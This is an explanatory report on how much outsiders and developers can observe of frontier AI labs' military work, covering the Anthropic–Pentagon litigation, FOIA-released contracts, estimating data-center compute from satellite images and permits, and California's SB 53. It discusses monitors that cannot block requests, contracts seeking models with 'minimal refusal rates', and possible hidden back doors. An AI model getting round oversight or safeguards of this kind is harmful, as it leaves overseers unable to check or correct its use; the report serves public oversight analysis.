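For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

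The two courts disagree about why officials acted against Anthropic. The California judge found that they had punished the company for taking the dispute to the press, while the appeals panel concluded that they had reacted to its refusal of a contract term. If the California judge is right, any company with similar objections has a reason to keep them private. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned the California court that the measures could chill professional debate, and trade associations reported that their members feared the same treatment. That fear could keep companies from discussing even unclassified facts about their contracts.

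### What 400 pages of contracts revealed

The Intercept, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records. It obtained the July 2025 contracts with all four companies and some later amendments, and reported on them in September 2026. The documents run to more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Only one document, OpenAI's, covers use on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other three companies.

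The contracts involve much more than a sale of software. The companies agreed to build prototypes for military uses ranging from logistics to automated decision-making. All four contracts also contain a section on "information sharing" that works in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies sensitive material, including:

- sets of test questions based on military uses
- briefings on missions and threats, which can inform how the companies develop and release their technology
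- plans for the military's future use of AI

In return, the companies promised to brief the Pentagon on how well their frontier models perform, what those models may soon be used for, and where the technology is heading. They also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified meetings.

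On paper, then, military work makes these labs easier for the Pentagon to observe. Three months after Harris and Harris complained that Washington knew too little about frontier models, the Pentagon had contracts that entitled it to briefings on them. Neither the public nor rival labs get any of this material.

How much the Pentagon learns depends on what the companies tell it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that labs' risk forecasts so far had contained little evidence and tended to stress risks that suited the labs, such as an AI arms race. She considers companies reporting on the dangers of their own products a conflict of interest. A promise to brief officials also doesn't prove that the briefings took place or were candid.

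OpenAI's amendment of February 27 goes further than briefings, with a clause that places OpenAI engineers with the military to help government staff install and use the company's system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the documents seemed to be the first to spell out the extent of such collaboration. She thought this closeness cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use.

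Later versions of the contracts add deliverables (items the companies must supply). The government blacked out their descriptions, citing the FOIA exemptions for military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The confidentiality exemption doesn't depend on classification, so some of this text would probably be blacked out in a civilian contract too.

The Intercept writes that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating one of these amendments, which would have put Claude on classified networks under new terms. The California court traces the dispute to the talks about GenAI.mil. Both accounts involve the same two restrictions, but with most of the drafts secret, even which negotiation led to the dispute remains uncertain.

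### Two versions of an OpenAI clause

Two of the OpenAI documents cover the same subject, but the government redacted them very differently. The first, labeled P00003, is an updated version of the 2025 prototype contract. The text under one deliverable, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", is readable. It defines Mission Models as OpenAI models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. When Biddle asked the public version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it refused.

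The second document is the amendment of February 27, which allows OpenAI's services on classified networks. It has the same heading, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. In another section, called "System Oversight", only the title is readable.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that P00003 was a draft. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the department had proposed the phrase, OpenAI had rejected it, and the department had agreed to remove it before signing. There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. In a separate paper signed on February 6, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version of P00003. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case also first confirmed to Biddle that the document was the executed contract. Hours later, after Biddle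 had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard that answer.

A Pentagon official then suggested that the document might have been a draft and promised to explain how it came to be released, but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had shared the final text when Biddle published his article. In a separate dispute, The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and it discloses the lawsuit in its reports.

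The explanation that the document was a draft may well be true, since officials who handle records requests make mistakes and a lawyer could easily confirm the wrong file. But by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, so the only dispute is about what OpenAI accepted. The department's later denial covers only one phrase in "any active" contract, so the executed contract could ask for something similar in different words, or for much less. The heading in the February 27 amendment does show that some version of the Mission Models work remained after the negotiations.

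If the document was released by mistake, as the Pentagon maintains, outsiders have their best description of this work only because of that mistake. From the February 27 amendment alone, they would know that OpenAI was testing and refining something called a Mission Model, but they would have to guess what it was.

Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Biddle reads the deal as ultimately allowing any use that the government considers legal. The missing text of the "System Oversight" section might explain who checks for forbidden uses and what happens when they find one. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but they don't cover classified networks, so its absence is very weak evidence about the agreements that do.

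### What the developers themselves can see

The quarrel with Anthropic made more information public than the Pentagon's announcements had. Amodei, Trump and Hegseth argued about contract terms in public statements and social media posts. Once Anthropic sued, its emails with the department and details of the draft terms also entered the court file. Hegseth's January 9 memorandum was also public, and outsiders could infer from it that later AI contracts would contain an "any lawful use" clause, even if nobody released the contracts.

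The court file contains the best available evidence on how little a developer sees. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot stop a request, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The company also cannot read the prompts, alter the model after delivery or shut it down. Its work largely ends once it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before they allow it into use. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. Its ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare therefore rested only on the contract, and the company had no technical means of telling whether the military complied.

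The government had accused Anthropic of keeping a back door into its models, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could see. The government had an equally strong reason to prove otherwise, but it failed to. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Because the two sides disagreed about nearly everything else, this is unusually solid evidence about a classified system.

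Amodei's public remarks fit the court record. When Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know. The Intercept, which reports the exchange, also cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article that said US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Outsiders learned of this through the press, and it is not clear that Anthropic had any better source.

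Developers can sometimes learn from business partners how their models are used. An unnamed Anthropic executive spoke to a software vendor about the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Under Secretary Emil Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling the company a risk. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products.

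OpenAI describes a very different arrangement in its public account of the February agreement. It says the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety stack (the filters and monitors around a model), and OpenAI staff with clearances stay involved. The clause on placing engineers with the military supports the claim about staff. If OpenAI does run the filters on the classified network, it may see and block far more than Anthropic could.

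OpenAI had a reason to emphasize control, since it had just taken a deal that its rival had refused on principle. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account while the oversight section is secret. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published, but he was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut off his own company. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, only its cleared staff could learn how officers use the model, and most employees aren't cleared.

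Less is public about Google's terms. If Google has to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, as Alex Turner said, it has less control than OpenAI claims to have. This doesn't show whether Google can see the prompts. The employees who signed the letter expected that it could not.

| Developer | Best public evidence | Can it read the military's prompts? | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
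| Anthropic | Court findings that the government did not dispute | No | Trains refusals into the model, but cannot block a request after delivery |
| OpenAI | Its own account and a heavily redacted contract | Not public | Runs its own filters, by its own account |
| Google | A former researcher's statement | Not public | Adjusts filters at the government's request, according to Turner |
| xAI | Contract papers that do not cover classified networks | Not public | Not public |

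### Altered models and the research behind them

Claude Gov is a variant made for the customer (step 3), which goes beyond running an existing commercial model on a classified network (step 2). Anthropic confirmed in court that Claude Gov has different safeguards from the commercial version. By January 2026 its usage policy also permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

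In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court still relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency when it accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. That agency appears to be the CDC.

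That ruling gives developers another reason to make special military models. The judges upheld the designation because the way Anthropic trained its models might restrict what the military could do, even though the company could not access them after delivery. The same reasoning might apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A supplier can lower its risk of designation by training a version that refuses fewer requests.

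If a developer only trains a commercial model to refuse less, public tests of the commercial version would probably still be a good guide to the new version's skill at mathematics or programming. But those tests would reveal little about its behavior in the uses that worry outsiders most, such as choosing targets or planning a cyberattack, because the commercial version refuses to help with them.

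Nothing in the released contracts or the court file shows that a lab has made its main research or training secret for the Pentagon. The sums involved also make it unlikely that these contracts pay for frontier training. A contract with a ceiling of $200 million over two years pays at most about $50 million per half-year on average. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026:

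$50 million ÷ $8,950 million ≈ 0.6 percent

A lab could classify research it funds itself, so the comparison is not proof. The deliverables the government blacked out could also include work on the models themselves. But a company would be giving up a lot of commercial freedom for a very small contract.

The information-sharing terms are a more plausible way for military work to affect a lab's main models. The companies may receive military test questions and briefings on threats, and the contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A lab could use this material to decide what to improve in its next general model. Customers could measure the improvement, but they would not know that the military had influenced it. The contract language permits this, though no released document shows that it has happened.

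The training of these models is partly hidden from the Pentagon too. In his memorandum against Anthropic, Michael complained that the department would have to operate a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model of its kind. The military can monitor how its staff use a model without knowing how the developer trained it, and Anthropic, which knows how it trained Claude, can't see how the military uses it. The department's tests before deployment can only partly make up for not knowing how a model was trained.

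Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows that officials can also learn about new abilities without a defense contract. Although it was suing the government at the time, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access to the model. It announced the model publicly on April 7, 2026. According to news reports from later that month, which the California court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. Anthropic also published the model's test scores, so the public learned what it could do, though later than the government.

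## What an AI data center on Energy Department land shows

A data center leaves much more evidence than a contract does. It needs cooling equipment, power lines and permits, and a very large one takes years to build. The Department of Energy is inviting private companies to build data centers on its land, much of it at former nuclear weapons sites. Government ownership of the land might help hide the computers, or just give outsiders more records to read.

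### The land program so far

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites as suitable for building data centers quickly, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists the four it chose in July to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department then asked companies to propose projects on long leases, at their own expense.

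The biggest project so far is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio that was not one of the four. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, broke ground there in March 2026 on a 10-gigawatt data center. It also plans 10 gigawatts of new power generation, 9.2 of them from natural gas, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it would rent the data center for ten years. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that SB Energy will build and own it, partly on private land beside the federal property, and that Nvidia will supply all the chips and guarantee part of the financing. Axios gives the computing capacity as 8 gigawatts, and the department's 10 gigawatts presumably includes cooling and other overhead.

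The Energy Department chose Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus at Paducah. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion. NextEra Energy, a power company, will build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Brookfield will lease about 600 acres and could open the first parts in 2028, according to WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed*.

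Savannah River is further behind. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. MeriTalk noted that any lease still depends on the negotiations, permits, and safety and security reviews.

The other two sites have no announced developer. Companies submitted proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge, but in August 2026 the department was turning them down for now so that it could complete and sign the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). RadWaste & Materials Monitor reported that the department had identified nearly 44,000 acres in Idaho for possible leasing and planned to choose developers by December 19, 2025. The department does not appear to have announced a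 choice. In December 2026 it named Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee, but not Idaho, as possible hosts for a separate program of nuclear campuses (Erblat and Merzbach (2026), *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*).

| Site | Developer | Planned power | Known tenant | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | OpenAI | Groundbreaking in March 2026 |
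| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | None by July 2026 | Developer chosen, final documents unsigned in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | None | Lease under negotiation |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None set | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | None set | None | No announced choice |

### Leased land and laboratory machines

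At all three active sites, the government owns at least some of the land, a private developer builds and runs the data center, and an AI company is supposed to rent the computing capacity. At Paducah, nobody outside the talks knew which company that would be. A Brookfield spokesperson said in July that discussions with commercial partners were continuing, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center and gas power complex* (2026).

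POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* explains that one of the laws behind the Paducah lease, the Hall Amendment of 1993, covers property the department does not need at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. A tenant there is much like a business on a closed army base. Being on the site does not by itself make the tenant's work classified or require its engineers to hold security clearances.

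The government could become a customer as well as a landlord. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Idaho applicants may discuss supplying computing to the department. If a developer did this for weapons research, one hall might be locked to outsiders while the next was used to train a commercial chatbot. Overhead photographs would look the same whether or not the building was shared in this way.

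A machine inside a weapons laboratory is a very different case. OpenAI agreed to put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from Los Alamos and the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the model, and Los Alamos planned to run the machine on a classified network. OpenAI said its researchers with clearances would advise on safety where the work concerned nuclear security. The public therefore knows roughly which model the laboratory received, who can use it and what computer it runs on, but only people with clearances can see what the scientists ask it.

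Venado is also small by the standards of commercial AI. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each about as powerful as an H100, and probably draws only a few megawatts. Los Alamos publishes these specifications, which nobody could have worked out from a satellite image.

The Genesis Mission extends this kind of cooperation. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. The following month, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google offered scientists at all 17 national laboratories access to an AI research assistant. Anthropic's participation became doubtful after its break with the government in February 2026.

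These agreements bring company models to government scientists. Nothing public shows that they have moved any company's own research or training into a national laboratory, so the AI companies remain as observable as before, except for what the scientists do with the models. That could change as the government builds larger computers. In October 2025 the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A computer of that size could train a large model, though it would also need so much power and cooling that it would be visible in satellite images.

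### Measuring a site from outside

An outside analyst first has to find the data center. Satellite images are poorly suited to finding one from scratch because it can look much like other industrial buildings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The land program removes this problem because the department announces the sites. For Oak Ridge, it also posted aerial footage of the empty parcels on YouTube.

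The analyst can then follow construction by satellite. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters across, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial pictures show much finer detail. A commercial picture of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

Such pictures can show that a company has announced progress too early. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from earlier that month and found that workers hadn't yet finished the foundations. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the steel visible in later images wasn't close to complete until around August.

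Cooling equipment is the best clue to how much computing a finished building can do. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the building has to get rid of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to turn a picture of fans into an estimate of power:

1. Identify the type of cooling and count the units on the roof and around the building.
2. Estimate the capacity of each unit from its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products.
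3. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. The result is IT power, the amount available for computing equipment.
4. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE, the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

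Estimates are not always so close. The same cooling unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The researchers had tuned the model on some of those figures, however, so it may be less accurate than this range suggests. A further analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80 percent of cases.

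The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans, although each can house tens of thousands of chips. For the first Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300 megawatts.

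Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that these images reveal when a data center starts up and which substations are under load, often before the owner announces it. SatVu is advertising its own product, but the physics is sound, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose.

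Drones may be less useful on federal land. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration barred them from flying low over seven Energy Department sites, including Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge, but not Paducah or Portsmouth. Savannah River also covers 310 square miles, so a data center there could be miles from the nearest public road. Analysts would then lack the ground photographs that help identify equipment elsewhere.

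Permits contain details that pictures don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air permit that lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Gas turbines need one too, and the application often includes blueprints and the owner's name. Permits and pictures are most useful together. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but an aerial photograph from April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

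Federal law requires Energy Department sites to follow state air-pollution rules, so most of these permits should still exist on leased land. County building permits are less certain, because local building rules don't normally bind the federal government and a tenant might argue that it is exempt too.

How much an analyst can learn from water records depends on the cooling design. Paducah's cooling system will recirculate its fluid and release the heat into the air, without the plume of vapor that rises from many industrial plants. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared its water use to that of a McDonald's. Officials expect the data center and gas plant together to draw up to five million gallons a day, so presumably the power plant accounts for nearly all of it. If so, an analyst could learn very little about the computing from the water figure, but could still count the outdoor fans that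 release the heat.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. More than half of the world's AI chips may therefore be in buildings that Epoch AI's tracker, the best-known public one, hasn't listed. Large American sites are probably the least likely to be missing, since Epoch AI started with the United States and prioritizes larger sites.

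### From megawatts to training compute

A power estimate allows a rough calculation of how much training a site could do. Take 1 gigawatt, the size planned for Savannah River. Suppose that overhead adds 25 percent to the power the computing equipment uses, and that the equipment needs 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.25 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 570,000 H100-equivalents

If each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and the whole site trains one model for 90 days at 40 percent of that peak, the total is:

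5.7 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

These assumptions describe a building full of H100s, which a developer would be unlikely to buy today. A newer Nvidia chip, the B200 in a GB200 server, draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and other equipment, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts. The chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so each H100-equivalent needs only about 0.83 kilowatts.

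The figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Developers may find it harder to keep the chips fully busy at that speed, so the low case below assumes 25 percent of peak.

| | H100-era assumptions | Current, low | Current, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power ÷ IT power | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
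| Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| H100-equivalents at 1 GW | 570,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Peak FLOP per second, each | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of peak | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| FLOP in 90 days | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

The current assumptions raise the estimate by a factor of 2 to 3.5. If the 1 gigawatt figure is itself an estimate from satellite images, an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction widens the range to between 2.4 × 10²⁷ and 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Savannah River will also open with newer chips than these, and if those chips do twice as much work per kilowatt, every FLOP estimate doubles.

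Together, these uncertainties about the hardware change the estimate by a factor of less than four. How the developer uses the site matters more. As with Colossus 2, a 30-day run on a quarter of the chips would lower the bottom of the range, here to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better pictures would barely reduce the uncertainty about use.

By the same arithmetic, Portsmouth could perform roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days with 8 gigawatts for computing. Under the H100-era assumptions, Venado could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, less than a two-hundredth of the 1-gigawatt site's total. A state could easily hide a machine like Venado, but training a frontier model on it would take unreasonably long.

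An estimate of this kind leaves three important questions open, one of which is who the tenant is. Epoch AI notes that it sometimes cannot find out who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even after a perfect analysis of the building. OpenAI's lease in Ohio is public because OpenAI announced it. The cooling equipment at Savannah River would look the same whether the tenant was a government agency or a private company.

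Another question is whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Frequent thermal images might hint at the answer, because training usually keeps a site busy day and night, while customers' demand rises and falls. But a handful of images a week would miss this pattern, and research jobs run during quiet hours can obscure it.

The quality of the resulting model is even harder to infer from the data center. Two labs can use the same amount of compute and get very different results because one has better data or methods.

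### Public records at Paducah and Savannah River

Two regulated cooperatives will supply power to the Paducah campus. Big Rivers Electric will provide it wholesale and Jackson Purchase Energy will deliver it. The Kentucky Public Service Commission has to approve their agreement and, according to POWER, has authority over how the cooperatives divide costs and set rates. To judge whether other customers would end up paying for the data center, the commission needs to know how much power the campus will use and when.

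NextEra plans to add generation in stages as the computing load grows, so the filings could give outsiders a timetable of that growth years ahead. But utilities can ask regulators to keep prices and customer details confidential, and the only customer they name might be Brookfield, the developer. The filings could therefore disclose the amount of power without identifying the tenant.

Paducah's finances show why outsiders need records of this kind. Brookfield expects about 70 percent of the $100 billion to go on equipment such as servers and chips. Its coalition has announced a computing load of more than 1.2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's cost model puts servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt:

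1.2 GW × $26 billion ≈ $31 billion, compared with $70 billion announced

Brookfield may be counting later phases or replacement chips, or the headline figure may be too high. The approved power agreement and the number of cooling units should eventually show whether the site is bigger than announced.

Savannah River is supposed to have about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear energy. If the data center buys nothing from a utility, state regulators may have no power agreement to approve, and outsiders would lose the kind of record they can expect at Paducah. They would still have other records, because the turbines need air permits and the partners want to send power to the grid, which would require a connection agreement. A reactor normally needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose proceedings are largely public, but the Energy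 Department can authorize some reactors itself.

These records would give only a loose upper limit on the site's computing, because the planned generation is twice what the data center needs. It is also unclear whether the planned 1 gigawatt includes cooling, which makes a difference of 20 to 40 percent.

A filing can also show that a project's first phase is much smaller than the headline figure. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* reports that early filings for the 10-gigawatt Portsmouth project in Ohio included a request to connect a first phase of only 800 megawatts, with a target of 2028. Someone who knew only about the groundbreaking might expect OpenAI to have more than ten times as much computing there by then.

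Such records have become public even for a secret agency's data center. In 2014, a Utah state committee ordered the city of Bluffdale to give The Salt Lake Tribune its water records for the National Security Agency's large data center there. The agency had objected that outsiders could use the records to work out the center's computing power. That objection is good evidence that utility records matter, and the committee's order shows that a state body may not defer to federal secrecy. The records did not show whose messages the agency was storing.

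### What could close these channels

Faster environmental review would mean that some of the most informative documents are never written. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency has to consider the effects of its decisions, including a decision to lease land. A full environmental impact statement can include hundreds of pages on a project's power, water and layout. A categorical exclusion lets the agency skip that study for types of action it expects to do little harm. The department has indicated that it would apply these exclusions "liberally" to the Idaho projects, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*.

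Other documents would still exist. Hogan Lovells notes that developers in Idaho would have to find their own electricity and buy water rights on the open market, because the department will not share its own. Both would normally leave records with utilities or the state. State air permits are also separate from the federal review. Outsiders would probably still learn the basic size of the project, but later and in less detail.

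A 2025 executive order on nuclear reactors for national security, one of the orders behind the Savannah River project, directs the Energy Department to start designating AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate. That designation could give officials stronger grounds for withholding details of a site's power supply. No such designation appears to have been made public for any of the three active projects.

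The government could also restrict satellite pictures. The Commerce Department licenses American imaging satellites and can order their operators, for national security reasons, to limit what they collect or release. The government can also buy exclusive rights to pictures, as it did in 2001 with one company's images of Afghanistan. Such limits would affect American researchers most. Epoch AI buys images from the American company Vantor, but it also uses images from Airbus, a European company, and free ones from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Foreign firms might agree to an American request, but China would keep using its own satellites, so the Chinese government might be able to observe a site that the American public could not.

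Developers could also put cooling equipment under a roof, as in some Amazon designs, though Epoch AI expects this to become harder as chips pack more power into less space. Or they could spread the work over many smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that it may miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that small ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Ten or eleven sites just under 100 megawatts would add up to about a gigawatt. To train one model across them, a developer would need fast connections between sites and training methods that tolerate delay, and it would have to obtain power, permits and staff for each one. Each extra site would also give local officials and reporters another chance to notice the project.

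The land program, by contrast, attracts developers because federal sites have room for enormous projects in one place. A developer would need more than a hundred data centers below 100 megawatts each to hide a project the size of Portsmouth.

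## Which disclosure and secrecy laws apply to a lab with classified work

Outsiders can learn about a lab's buildings from satellite pictures and permits, but they depend partly on disclosure laws to learn about its models and finances. Nearly all of these laws make some exception for national security. Outsiders lose little information to these exceptions when the public can buy the same model that the military uses, but they can lose nearly all of it when only the military has the model.

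### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database, lists the main duties. Some of them apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- publish a framework that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
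- publish a transparency report when deploying a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or other serious crimes without supervision, or evade control. None of the duties requires a lab to publish its training compute.

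A model sold to the public remains covered even if the military also uses it in secret. The developer must still publish a report on it, but the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The developer can therefore leave any lawful military use of the model out of its risk assessment.

A variant made only for classified use is a harder case. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and the Pentagon is a third party. On a plain reading, a developer that delivers a substantially modified model to the military must publish a report on it, but several provisions allow the developer to avoid doing so.

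Each developer defines in its own framework when a modification is large enough to require a new report. Anthropic could decide, for example, that Claude Gov's different safeguards don't make it a substantially modified model. The law also doesn't count a delivery as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's work on its Mission Models is classed as testing, evaluation and refinement, so the company could argue that at least the early deliveries were not deployments.

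If a report is due, the developer may remove anything it must withhold to protect national security or obey federal law. It must keep the full text for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. If the variant's existence is secret, the public might not even see a notice that something is missing.

The act's broadest exception applies where the act "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. The contract then prevails, but only to the extent of the conflict. For example, a clause forbidding OpenAI to describe its Mission Models would not excuse it from reporting on ChatGPT. But the Pentagon and the company write the contract, and if the clause is secret, outsiders can't check whether the conflict is real. No court appears to have interpreted this provision.

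Two of the remaining duties could still matter for classified work, and one is the duty to report incidents. A developer would have to report a loss of control that caused a death or injury even if it happened on a military network, unless a contract forbade the report. But the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that cannot read the military's prompts may never discover it.

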